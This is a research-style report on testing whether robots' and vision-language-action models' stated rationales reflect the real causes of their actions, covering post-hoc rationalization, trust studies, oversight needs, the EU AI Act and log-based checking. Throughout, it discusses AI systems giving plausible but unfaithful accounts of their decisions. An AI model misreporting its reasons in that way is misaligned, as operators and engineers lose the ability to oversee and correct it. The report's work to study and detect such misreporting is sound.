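# Checking whether a robot's stated reasons are the real causes of its decisions

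## What a robot's rationale is and what would make it faithful

A robot's rationale is the reason it gives, in words a person can read, for an action it took or is about to take. Self-driving cars, delivery robots and robot arms increasingly produce them. People use these rationales to decide whether to approve or override an action, or to work out afterwards what went wrong. This is safe only if the rationale reflects the process that produced the action.

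Take a delivery robot that drives along a street, stops at a crossing and outputs the sentence "I stopped because a pedestrian was about to cross". At least four things could have stopped it:

- The cameras picked up a person stepping towards the kerb, and that detection led to the stop.
- The traffic light was red, and the robot would have stopped with nobody in sight.
- The robot lost track of its position on the map (a localization fault), and a safety routine cut power to the wheels.
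- Human operators always slowed at this spot in the recordings from which the robot learned to drive. The robot picked up the habit and now stops there whatever the scene holds.

All four stops look the same to a bystander, but they have different decision causes. A decision cause is a factor, inside the system or in its input, that helped produce the action. A rationale is faithful if it correctly reports the decision causes. The robot's sentence is faithful if the detected pedestrian led to the stop, and unfaithful if the light, the fault or the habit did, even if a pedestrian was standing at the kerb.

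The robot may also have braked for both the pedestrian and the red light, so a rationale that names only one of them is true but incomplete. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) is about language models that explain human choices, but one of its requirements applies to robots too. An account that names several causes should make clear whether they are rivals, joint contributors or steps in one chain. Otherwise, listing more causes only makes the account harder to test.

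### The software between the camera and the wheels

A robot's policy is the part of its software that maps observations to actions. It can be a few hand-written rules or a large neural network. The observations usually include camera images and the ego state, which is the robot's own speed, heading and recent path. The actions may be wheel speeds or, in driving, a short series of points for the vehicle to pass through over the next few seconds.

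A policy can choose an action from the ego state alone, without using the cameras. A robot that is already slowing down will probably stop, so a policy can learn to continue whatever the robot was doing. This is a shortcut, meaning that the policy relies on an easy statistical cue instead of the evidence it should use. Habitually slowing at one particular spot is also a shortcut.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural policy that takes images and text and outputs robot actions. Some VLAs also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) study a driving policy of this type. It receives camera images and the vehicle's own state, then writes a description of the scene, a justification for the next move and a short command such as "yield" or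 "turn right" before it outputs the path.

### Three ways a rationale arises

In some robots, a planner or a set of explicit rules chooses the action, and software can read the rationale off the rule that fired. Suppose the delivery robot runs the rule "stop when a person near the kerb is moving towards the road". The sentence about the pedestrian is then a translation of that rule into English. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argued for using models that are interpretable by design in high-stakes decisions. She wrote that such models provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model computes. One of her examples predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years by checking a short list of rules in order. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior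 offences, then for anyone with more than three. The reason for a prediction of arrest is the rule that matched. *Explaining Explaining* makes a related proposal for human-robot teams, describing agents that run on a knowledge base and use machine-learned data as a supplement.

A robot's stated reasons still need checking when it decides by rules. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that has to be verified. Their example was attention, the weights a network gives to parts of its input. Researchers had presented attention as an explanation in itself until later work cast doubt on that. The delivery robot would give the same reason if the neural detector that supplies the rule's "person" had responded to a litter bin, or if a low-level brake had acted before the planner did.

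A different arrangement leaves the policy unchanged and adds a separate model that takes the scene and the chosen action and generates text that fits both. This text is a post-hoc rationale, one written after the action has been chosen. If the model learns from explanations that people wrote, it learns to sound like those people. Jacovi and Goldberg use this set-up as an example of text that has no guarantee of faithfulness.

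Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, tried to narrow the gap between a self-driving car's stated reasons and the real causes of its decisions. Their controller turned dashcam images into acceleration and changes of course, and their text generator received those outputs along with features of the images. They called a text based only on the controller's output a rationalization, and one based on its internal state an introspective explanation. To produce introspective explanations, they either gave the generator the controller's attention map or penalised the generator for attending to different parts of the image than the controller did.

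Annotators wrote the training sentences by watching nearly 7,000 clips of people driving and describing, as a driving instructor might, what the driver was doing and why. The sentences were therefore observers' guesses about human drivers, as Kim and colleagues acknowledged. They added that nobody could obtain a true account of what the controller was doing. So when aligned attention improved the generated sentences, it improved their match with the observers' guesses. Alignment makes the generator attend to the same regions as the controller, but it cannot show that the object named in the sentence, rather than something else in that region, caused the controller to brake.

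In reasoning VLAs one network generates both the rationale and the action, with the rationale first. Write o for the observation, z for the reasoning text and a for the action. Foutter and colleagues describe the policy π as a product of two steps:

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

The network generates the text from the observation, then generates the action from both the text and the observation. Because the text is an input to the action, it can be a real cause of what the robot does, which a post-hoc rationale cannot be. But the network can also bypass the text and base the action directly on the images and ego state. For example, the delivery robot's network could generate its sentence about the pedestrian from the camera image, then output a stop action because the ego state shows falling speed.

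In an example from Foutter and colleagues, a fallen tree blocks a car's lane. The car's written rationale is that the next lane is clear and a dashed centre line permits crossing, and the car changes lane. For the rationale to be faithful, those considerations must have determined the manoeuvre. Without the tree, the car should carry straight on.

### Rationales for a frog

Some researchers openly aimed to produce reasons that need not mirror the machine's computation. The best-known early work came from a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology that included Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl, with Brent Harrison at the University of Kentucky. They used Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog must cross a busy road and then a river of floating logs.

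Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, asked 12 people to play the game while thinking aloud, and collected 225 pairs of moves and spoken reasons. They used these pairs to write a grammar that could generate many more such sentences. They then trained a translation network to turn a game state, a move and the resulting state into a sentence. On test examples, the network's sentence matched the correct grammar rule 69 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the map, while always picking the most common rule scored 17 to 20 per cent. The score measures agreement with what a human player would have said in that position, and doesn't test whether the sentence describes how the game-playing agent picked its move.

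In a second experiment, the group tested whether people liked the sentences. Fifty-three adults imagined that they were confined to a protective dome and depended on robots to fetch their food. They watched three robots do the task in identical ways. One gave generated rationales, another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the last displayed numerical values. More participants ranked the robot with rationales first for satisfaction than either of the others, and both differences were statistically significant. One participant felt that its sentences let people get into the robot's mind.

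Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues' follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), replaced the artificial grammar with real speech. The game paused for ten seconds after every move so the player could explain it aloud, and 60 players explained over 2,000 moves. The researchers trained two versions of the generator on this data, one that received a window of seven by seven squares around the frog and one that received the whole board.

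In the rating study, 128 people watched five moves, each accompanied by a generated rationale, a random sentence from the collection and a human explanation that the researchers had picked as the best. Participants rated how far each sentence gave them confidence in the character, looked human-made, adequately justified the move and helped them understand why the agent made it. Generated rationales beat random sentences on all four counts, though the group conceded that this was a low bar. The hand-picked human explanations scored highest. Another 65 people compared the two generators and preferred the one given the whole board, by 48 to 15 for confidence in the agent, 46 to 17 for explaining a failure and 45 to 18 for explaining unexpected behaviour.

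These ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness. The five moves came from human players, so the sentences could not have reported the causes of a machine's decisions. The preference for the whole-board generator is a stronger reason for doubt. Ehsan and colleagues had chosen the small window because a learning agent could play well with that view alone. Such an agent could not have acted on a log outside the window, yet people preferred the generator that could mention one.

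### Faithful, plausible, functional, justifying

People who call a rationale "good" may mean any of four properties, and a rationale can have one without the others.

A robot's rationale is faithful if the reasons it states are the actual causes of its decision. For example, if a localization fault halts a delivery robot and the robot outputs "I stopped because I lost my position", the rationale is faithful, even if it doesn't reassure anyone.

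A rationale is plausible if a person finds it convincing. The sentence about the pedestrian will convince almost anyone who sees somebody at the kerb, even if the robot stopped for another reason.

Functional reasoning is reasoning text that improves task performance, whether or not it is faithful. For example, if the robot has fewer collisions when it writes a chain of thought, the text is functional. But the benefit might come entirely from the scene description rather than from the stated reason for the manoeuvre.

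A justification is a reason that would make the action right, whether or not it caused the action. "A child ran into the road" justifies an emergency stop even if the detector missed the child and a loose cable stopped the robot.

People most easily confuse justification with faithfulness because both concern why the robot stopped. Suppose a pedestrian is about to cross just as a localization fault cuts power to the wheels. A separate text generator receives the camera image and the fact that the robot has stopped, and it writes that the robot stopped for the pedestrian. The pedestrian justifies stopping, but the explanation is unfaithful because the fault caused the stop. An operator who believes the explanation will conclude that the robot yields to pedestrians, but the robot may not stop for one when localization is working.

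The reverse case, a faithful rationale that doesn't justify the decision, is less comfortable to read but more useful to an engineer. For example, "I stopped because I always slow down here" doesn't justify stopping, but if it is faithful, an engineer can use it to find a defect in the training data.

Agreement with behaviour does not guarantee faithfulness either, as Rudin shows with software that predicts reoffending. Suppose the original model uses age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model, built to explain it, could reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race but would still misstate what the original computes. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool used in American courts. ProPublica fitted a simple model that depended on race and alleged that COMPAS did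 too, but Rudin holds that COMPAS may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. The same problem can arise with the delivery robot, because people tend to cross when the traffic light is red. A generator that attributes every stop to a pedestrian will therefore fit the robot's behaviour well even if the robot responds only to the light.

### Is a convincing but unfaithful rationale worth having?

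Ehsan and colleagues argued in favour of rationales in a human style in 2017. People need no technical background to understand these rationales, which may increase rapport, confidence and willingness to use the system. They are also quick to produce, which matters when a person and a robot work side by side, and the group accepted a loss of accuracy in exchange for that speed. The approach draws on the observation that people often lack access to the causes of their own behaviour and make up a plausible reason when pressed. Listeners accept such reasons and learn something from them.

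Wang draws on similar psychology but is more skeptical. People can give convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes an experimenter has secretly manipulated, so a convincing reason is poor evidence of how a decision was made. In his view, a model that writes plausible reasons has shown only that it can write them, and hasn't yet explained anything. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, take a position somewhere in between. They value generated rationales because the language suits ordinary users, but they also want the rationales to be honest and suggest that this will require some form of fact checking.

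The critics go further and hold that such a rationale can do more harm than no rationale at all. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for that judge. Rudin argues that if an explanation agrees with the original model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and a user who cannot tell which cases are wrong has no reason to trust it in any of them. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, also warns that fluent explanations may give a false sense of understanding.

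A rationale can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a system highlights random content words whenever its output is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and perform better, even though the highlights show nothing about how the system reached its output.

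Much of the disagreement depends on what the listener will do next. A customer waiting for a parcel, who only wants to know that the robot has not broken down, loses little if the stated reason is a good guess. An engineer who retunes the pedestrian detector because of a wrong rationale leaves the localization fault unfixed. Even in the Frogger studies, participants wanted detailed rationales after a failure largely so that they could find and fix the faulty step, which is where an unfaithful rationale does the most damage. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged that other kinds of explanation may have to supplement rationales when people need a deeper account.

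The claim that an unfaithful rationale is worse than none still rests on argument. Neither Jacovi and Goldberg nor Rudin ran an experiment comparing people who received an unfaithful rationale with people who received none. The claim is most persuasive where an investigator would open the logs without an explanation but may not bother after reading a convincing one.

Rudin recommends giving up opaque models. This advice is harder to follow for robots than for courts, where the inputs are a few columns of data. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, although she expects designers to build some of it in. A VLA is an opaque network, so anyone who supervises a robot that runs one has to test the rationales it generates.

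### Rationale validation

In this report, "rationale validation", which is not yet an established term, means testing whether a rationale is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg found that others use "fidelity", "trustworthiness", "descriptive accuracy" and "transparency" for roughly the same property as faithfulness. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), a study of models that judge persuasive images, has a section on "rationale faithfulness evaluation". The meaning of "rationale" also varies. In the Frogger papers, it means text that does not have to reveal how the system works, so a report of high-quality rationales in that tradition may concern only plausibility.

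Under this definition, some common practices do not count as validation. Asking people whether a rationale sounds right measures its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement of faithfulness altogether, arguing that a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also reject comparing a rationale with a reason that a human has marked as correct, because that reason reflects what the model should have done, while a faithful rationale must also explain the model's mistakes accurately.

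Faithfulness is a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so loses information. A determined critic will always find an input on which the explanation misdescribes the process. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call for graded measures that show when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given task or range of inputs. For the delivery robot, a useful finding might be that its statements about pedestrians are faithful in daylight at crossings with signals, but that nobody should rely on them at night.

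## What the human supervisor needs the rationale for

How faithful a robot's rationale must be depends on how the supervisor will use it. A supervisor can use it to approve an action beforehand, override the action while it runs, take over control, or find the fault afterwards. A false rationale does different damage in each case, and the time available to check it ranges from a second or two to several weeks.

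### Four decisions that rest on a rationale

Suppose the delivery robot waits at the kerb and asks a remote operator for permission before it crosses, giving the reason that the light is green and the road is clear. The robot can wait safely, so the operator might have half a minute, which is enough to compare the stated reason with the camera picture. Now suppose that reason is not the real one, and the robot proposes to cross because it always does so after standing still for 20 seconds. The light happens to be green, so she approves. If she approves the next fifty requests just as easily, she may no longer be checking the picture when the robot asks to cross at a red light.

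An operator has to decide whether to override a robot while it is moving. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels three metres in the two seconds she spends reading its rationale. Suppose it swerves towards the road, and its stated reason is that it is passing a parked van. Unless software blocks the swerve first, she must either believe the reason or stop the robot. A false rationale can lead her to let a dangerous swerve continue. It can also lead her to stop a robot that was avoiding something she could not see, leaving it in a cycle lane. She cannot check the reason in two seconds, so someone must have tested beforehand whether such rationales are reliable in similar situations.

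When an operator takes over, the robot has usually stopped or asked for help, and she has between a few seconds and a few minutes to respond, depending on what it is blocking. She uses the rationale to decide which problem to solve. If the robot reports that it stopped for a pedestrian but it actually stopped because it lost its position on the map, she will wait for the pedestrian to pass and hand control back to a robot that is still lost.

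*Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a takeover on a simulated construction site. A forklift blocks the view of a robot carrying a steel beam, and the robot pauses because its visibility score falls below a fixed limit. A worker asks why it stopped, then asks what would happen if someone guided it past the forklift. The software recomputes its safety constraints for that situation, without loosening any limit, and offers a mode in which the robot follows the worker closely. The worker can solve the problem because the stated reason is the constraint that triggered the pause. Xu and colleagues have not yet tested the system with users.

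Engineers look for faults after the event, and may have days or weeks to read logs, replay the scene and change one factor at a time. People have their best chance of catching a false rationale at this stage, provided they treat it as a claim to test. If they miss it, the engineer repairs the wrong component and every robot in the fleet keeps the fault.

### How much a rationale can improve approvals

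A faithful rationale can help the operator catch a robot's mistakes before approving its actions. Suppose the delivery robot proposes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong. A faithful rationale for a wrong action will often reveal the mistake, for example by citing a green light when the camera picture shows a red one. The operator rejects every action whose rationale has a visible flaw and accepts the rest.

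If flaws appear in the rationales for 80 per cent of 100 wrong actions and 5 per cent of 900 right ones, an operator who rejects every action with a flawed rationale will reject 80 wrong actions and 45 right ones. Of the 875 actions she accepts, 20 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to about 2.3 per cent, but the robot has to plan 45 good actions again.

In general, let p be the share of proposed actions that are wrong, h the share of wrong actions whose rationale shows a flaw, and f the share of right actions whose rationale shows one. The error rate among accepted actions is:

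p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The rationale helps the operator only if h is larger than f. If a generator writes an equally tidy sentence for every action, the two are equal. For example, if 100 of 1,000 actions are wrong and flaws appear in the rationales for 5 per cent of both the wrong and the right actions, the operator rejects 5 wrong actions and 45 right ones. Of the remaining 950 actions, 95 are wrong, so the error rate is still 10 per cent.

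Haste also reduces the benefit. If a hurried operator misses half of the flaws in the faithful rationales, h falls to 40 per cent and f to 2.5 per cent, and the error rate among accepted actions rises from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent.

An uninformative rationale does harm if it replaces a check that the operator would have made. Suppose that without a rationale she would study the camera picture, catch half of the wrong actions and reject 5 per cent of the right ones. About 5.5 per cent of the actions she approved would then be wrong. If a fluent rationale leads her to skip the picture, that share goes back up to 10 per cent. This is one way an unfaithful rationale could be worse than none, as Jacovi and Goldberg feared, but it depends on whether people do stop looking.

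A fall in the error rate doesn't prove that the rationales are faithful. A text generator might produce garbled sentences in heavy rain, when the robot also makes more mistakes. A supervisor who rejected decisions with garbled rationales would then prevent errors, even though the text didn't report what caused the decisions. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee a high h either, since a rationale can correctly report a bad reason that looks sound to anyone who can't see the street.

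### What people do with the reasons they get

In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues measured how different reasons change people's response to a robot's advice. In an online game, 91 participants each had 60 turns to dig up treasures hidden in a maze. Simulated drones searched the maze at the same time and recommended a path, which changed as their sensors picked up new evidence.

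When a new recommendation was likely to surprise the player, the drones gave a reason for it. Some players received a comparison of outcomes, such as the average number of moves needed to reach a treasure on the old and new paths. Others saw the evidence, which was a map marked with probabilities of finding a treasure. A control group received recommendations without reasons.

| | Comparison of outcomes | Probabilities on the map | No reason |
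|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Seconds per move when a reason was due | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Trust in the system, from 1 to 7 | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |

Players followed the advice most often when they received the outcome comparisons, yet they trusted that system significantly less than the one that showed probabilities. Neither system's trust score differed significantly from the control group's. So a supervisor's trust rating can poorly predict what she will do.

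The outcome comparisons are justifications in the sense of the previous section. They give a player a reason to take the path but little to dispute. Compliance helped players because the drones gave good advice, and Luebbers and colleagues warn that the same reasons from a less competent robot would have led people to accept bad recommendations. They recommend displaying the evidence when the person may know better than the robot. In their game, displaying the evidence took about 1.2 seconds more per decision than displaying a comparison of outcomes. An operator has time for that when approving an action, but perhaps not when overriding one.

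Ten graduate students watched recorded games and rated how useful a reason would be at various moments, on a scale from 1 to 5. Reasons given on every turn averaged 2.34, and reasons given on every fourth turn averaged 2.74. Reasons given only when the advice differed from what the player probably expected averaged 4.16. If real supervisors are similar, they will read a rationale most attentively when an action surprises them, and a false rationale can do the most damage then.

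Newer work suggests that people readily trust machines in a disagreement. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a healthcare robot for families contradicted what a person remembered. Participants tended to side with the robot and most often assumed that the person had forgotten or overlooked something. They did so whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency, so telling people more did not eliminate the overtrust.

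*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) separates useful persuasion from harmful persuasion, though it tested an AI system without a robot body. Participants made a choice, saw the system's suggestion and could then switch. Text explanations worked better than the alternatives among participants with earlier experience of AI. These participants switched to a correct suggestion 51.1 per cent of the time and to a wrong one 36.9 per cent of the time, so the explanations helped them only a little in telling good advice from bad.

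A possible reason is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critical review, describes an experiment that found this. When the model in that experiment was wrong, people performed best with the kinds of explanation they liked and trusted least.

None of this directly measures how often a supervisor acts on a robot's false rationale. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that manage electricity supply, assumes that a well-formed but wrong account misleads the operator who reads it, and acknowledges that this central assumption has not been tested on operators. It suggests testing this by asking about ten participants to pick out the corrupted accounts. Ten people could reveal a large effect, but an operator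 who wanted a number for the calculation above would need many more.

### Why trust and satisfaction cannot measure faithfulness

When a robot stops near a pedestrian at the kerb, a viewer cannot tell by watching whether the pedestrian or a localization fault caused the stop. If the robot gives the same reason in both cases, the viewer's ratings cannot distinguish the faithful rationale from the unfaithful one, even with a carefully worded questionnaire.

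Ratings do depend on how a robot presents its reasons. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) used 64 human demonstrations to train a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps. One part of its software, the symbolic planner, learned which sequences of actions, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, open a bottle. Another part, the haptic model, predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper. A third version of the software used both.

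The researchers then showed 150 people videos of the robot succeeding once and failing once. Each person saw the videos with no explanation, a live display of the planner, a live display of the forces, both displays, or a short text at the end summarising why the robot had succeeded or failed. Participants rated how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. Afterwards they watched a new attempt without any explanation and guessed each next action from eight options.

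| What people saw with the video | Trust, from 0 to 100 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.7 | 48% |
| Planner display | 81.9 | 64% |
| Force display | 75.7 | 54% |
| Both displays | 82.6 | 64% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59% |

Edmonds and colleagues concluded that the parts of a robot that earn the most trust need not be the parts that make it perform best. Their data support this only for the separate components. The combined software opened the bottles most reliably, and people who saw both displays trusted the robot most. The force data mattered a great deal for opening the bottle with the most difficult cap, but people who saw the force display did not trust the robot significantly more than people who saw only the video. Even this result is tentative, because trust did not differ significantly between the force and planner groups.

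The text summary is the closest of these explanations to a rationale. It significantly improved people's predictions compared with the video alone, but it didn't change their trust. A developer who judged it by trust would have rejected an explanation that helped people understand the robot.

People judge a robot more harshly for giving a wrong reason if they can see that the reason is wrong. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people simulated drives by an autonomous car. Each person watched three versions of nine scenarios, and the car drove identically in every version of a scenario. In one version, it correctly announced what it was doing and why, for instance braking because a pedestrian was crossing. In another, it announced the right action but a wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of the pedestrian. In the third, both the action and the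 reason were wrong.

A wrong reason alone lowered satisfaction with the explanation from 6.38 to 3.13 on a ten-point scale. It also lowered confidence in the car's driving from 5.16 to 3.68, although the driving had not changed. The share of ratings in which people would rather rely on the car than take control fell from about 37 to 24 per cent. When the announced action was also wrong, that share fell to 16 per cent.

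These viewers were comparing the sentence with the road in front of them, which doesn't test whether the sentence is faithful. Suppose the car had braked because its detector mistook the pedestrian for a cyclist. "A cyclist is crossing the road" would then be the faithful rationale, and an engineer could use it to identify what to repair. Viewers would still mark it down and prefer a generator that processed the image again and produced "pedestrian".

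Asking about both trust and satisfaction adds less information than it seems to. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) found that the two were strongly correlated, to a similar degree, for all three kinds of explanation it compared, so two high scores may reflect a single good impression. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier findings that a hedged tone, length and visual cues can all shift trust, though none of these is related to what caused a decision.

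People also report their own trust unreliably. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) had participants supervise a robot while doing another task, so that the researchers could infer trust from behaviour. Explanations had an effect at first, but it faded over several trials, and participants' survey answers did not reflect these changes. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) accordingly recommends pairing a trust questionnaire with a behavioural measure, such as how often people rely on the robot.

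A person's behaviour is better evidence of reliance, but it cannot show whether the robot deserves that reliance. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, use the term "justified trust" for confidence that matches what a robot can do and rests on enough information to understand its behaviour. Establishing that match requires evidence about the robot as well as the person. Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues, in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, rule out user perception and task performance as measures of faithfulness. They also note that an explanation should sometimes lower trust, for example when it reveals that a robot did the right thing for the wrong reason.

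### Predicting the robot as a test

In a more demanding test, people predict what the robot will do next. If a rationale gives the real causes of a decision, a reader should be able to predict how the robot will act when those causes change. Researchers call this property simulatability. Wachowiak and colleagues describe two versions of the test from earlier work. In forward simulation, people see a new situation and predict the action. In counterfactual simulation, they see a situation, an action and an explanation, and name a change that would have produced the correct action.

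A tester could describe a crossing with a red light and no pedestrian, and ask people whether the delivery robot will stop. Those who believed the robot's sentence about the pedestrian might predict that it will drive on. If it stops, the rationale has misled them about this case. Unlike a satisfaction score, the result of this test depends on what the robot does.

Love, Andriella and Alenyà, in *What Would I Do If...?*, ran such a test outside the laboratory. For 32 hours over four days, their robot tried to start conversations with passers-by in the entrance hall of a university building. It chose whom to address by scoring how engaged each person seemed, based on distance and eye contact, and multiplying that score by its confidence that it had detected the person's body correctly.

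The explanations came from a causal model of this procedure. Software changed one variable at a time, such as a person's distance, and looked for a threshold beyond which the robot would have decided differently. If it found one, it gave that variable as the reason. This method ensured that the rationale was faithful at least to the model of the robot's decision rule.

Each of 92 participants saw a picture of the scene in which the robot had just made a choice. A control group read only what the robot had tried to do. Another group also read the reason, for instance that it had addressed Person A because that person was looking at it. The rest read the reason plus a counterfactual sentence about whom the robot would have addressed otherwise. Everyone then predicted the robot's choice in an imagined version of the scene with one more person. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and "I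 don't know" 0.

People who read only the reason averaged 0.23 and the control group averaged 0.06, a difference that Love and colleagues report as significant. People who also read the counterfactual sentence averaged only 0.03, significantly less than those who read the reason alone. Love and colleagues suggest that the longer text may have been too much to take in. It may also have given the false impression that the robot had wanted to talk to somebody else and settled for Person A.

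Right answers outnumbered wrong ones by about seven among the 31 people who read the reason, two among the 30 in the control group and one among the 31 who read the longer version. The group averages differ by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation, and each person answered only one question, so the study gives modest support for the claim that a faithful reason helps people predict a robot. It also shows a weakness in using prediction to measure faithfulness, because people did worse with the extra sentence even though it came from the same causal model as the reason.

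An unfaithful rationale can also pass a prediction test if the stated cause and the real one usually occur together, as crossing pedestrians and red traffic lights do. A useful test includes cases where only one is present, such as a red light with nobody crossing or a pedestrian stepping out while the light is green.

Participants must also predict what the robot will do, which may differ from what it should do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a study of language models, told participants to guess the model's answer even when they thought the model was wrong. They guessed once without the explanation and again with it. That comparison matters for robots too, because even without an explanation, most people would predict that a delivery robot stops for pedestrians.

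Studies with human participants are slow and costly, so some researchers now ask a language model to predict the robot's decisions instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the model can do this without using the explanation. If it can predict the decisions from the scene alone, we can't learn anything about the rationale from its success.

### What the EU AI Act requires

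Three articles of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) are relevant to a robot's stated reasons, but none expressly requires those reasons to be the real causes of its decisions.

Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's capabilities and limits, including any ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A manufacturer could meet this duty with good documentation and readable logs, even if the robot never stated its reasons.

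Article 14, on human oversight, comes closest to covering the supervisor's four decisions. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system safely. The system must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An operator who receives false reasons arguably cannot interpret the robot's output correctly. Faithful rationales would then be a practical condition for compliance wherever oversight depends on them, but this is an inference from the article's wording, which sets no test for faithfulness.

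Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right applies when an organisation (the deployer) bases such a decision on the output of a system in one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include recruitment and credit scoring. The deployer must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A robot's choice to brake or swerve will seldom fall under this article.

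The Act treats only some robots as high-risk. A robot can qualify because it has one of the uses the Act lists, or because AI serves as a safety component in a product that needs outside approval under EU product law. Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to the rules on vehicle approval.

The high-risk duties, including Articles 13 and 14, are not yet in force. An amendment effective from 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

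## Checking a rationale against the robot's own records

An engineer investigating why a robot stopped can start with its log, the time-stamped file where its software saves sensor readings, conclusions and commands. Comparing a rationale with the log requires no new experiment. This works best when the robot's software passes named results between its parts, such as "person, score 0.82", because the engineer can look those results up.

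### Splitting the sentence into claims

"I stopped because a pedestrian was about to cross" contains several claims, and a log may support some of them and contradict others. The engineer writes them out separately:

- The robot perceived a pedestrian.
- The pedestrian mattered, meaning that the detection contributed to the stop.
- A rule or goal applied, such as giving way to people at crossings.
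- The robot intended to wait until the person had crossed.

For each claim, she then names the log entry that would confirm it and the one that would refute it. She should do this before opening the log, because a robot on a busy street detects so many things that some entry will fit almost any explanation.

Next, she compares times. A cause has to come early enough for the software to act on it. Suppose every detection is recorded with the time the camera took the picture, and the software needs 0.2 seconds to turn a picture into a brake command. A picture taken 0.1 seconds before braking came too late to cause it. If the camera and the brakes run on different clocks, she has to measure the difference first, since an error of half a second could reverse the recorded order of events.

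She then marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unrecorded. A missing entry refutes a claim only if the software would have written that entry had the claim been true. Otherwise she marks the claim as unrecorded.

The table applies this to the delivery robot, with invented figures. The robot began to brake 12.50 seconds into the recording, and its planner ignores any detection that scores below 0.60.

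| Claim | Entry to look for | What the log contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot perceived a pedestrian | A person detection scoring 0.60 or more | 0.31 at 12.20 s, 0.82 at 12.90 s | Confirmed |
| The pedestrian mattered | Such a detection by 12.30 s, with a link to the brake command | None until 12.90 s | Refuted |
| The rule about pedestrians applied | The rule firing before 12.50 s | It fired at 13.10 s | Refuted |
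| The robot intended to let the person cross | A "give way" goal in the planner before 12.50 s | The software does not save goals | Unrecorded |

The robot detected a pedestrian, but only 0.40 seconds after it began to brake, so the rationale is unfaithful. An engineer who only searched the log for a pedestrian would have accepted it.

The same log contains evidence for another cause. At 12.44 seconds, the robot's uncertainty about its position rose above the permitted limit, and at 12.50 seconds the brakes received a command labelled with the name of the safety routine. The label is much better evidence than the timing, because many other things happened just before 12.50 seconds.

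Timing can refute the claim that a pedestrian contributed to the robot's stop, but it can't confirm it. Suppose the robot detected a red light at 11.80 seconds and the pedestrian at 12.10 seconds, both early enough to cause the stop. To confirm that the pedestrian contributed, the engineer needs a log entry that connects the detection to the braking command, such as a planner record of the object the robot is braking for. Without one, she should mark the claim as unrecorded.

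### Reasons computed from the decision itself

Some software preserves this connection by building each explanation from the same numbers used to choose the action. *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that explains the moves of SemaFORR in this way. SemaFORR steers a robot through a building without a map.

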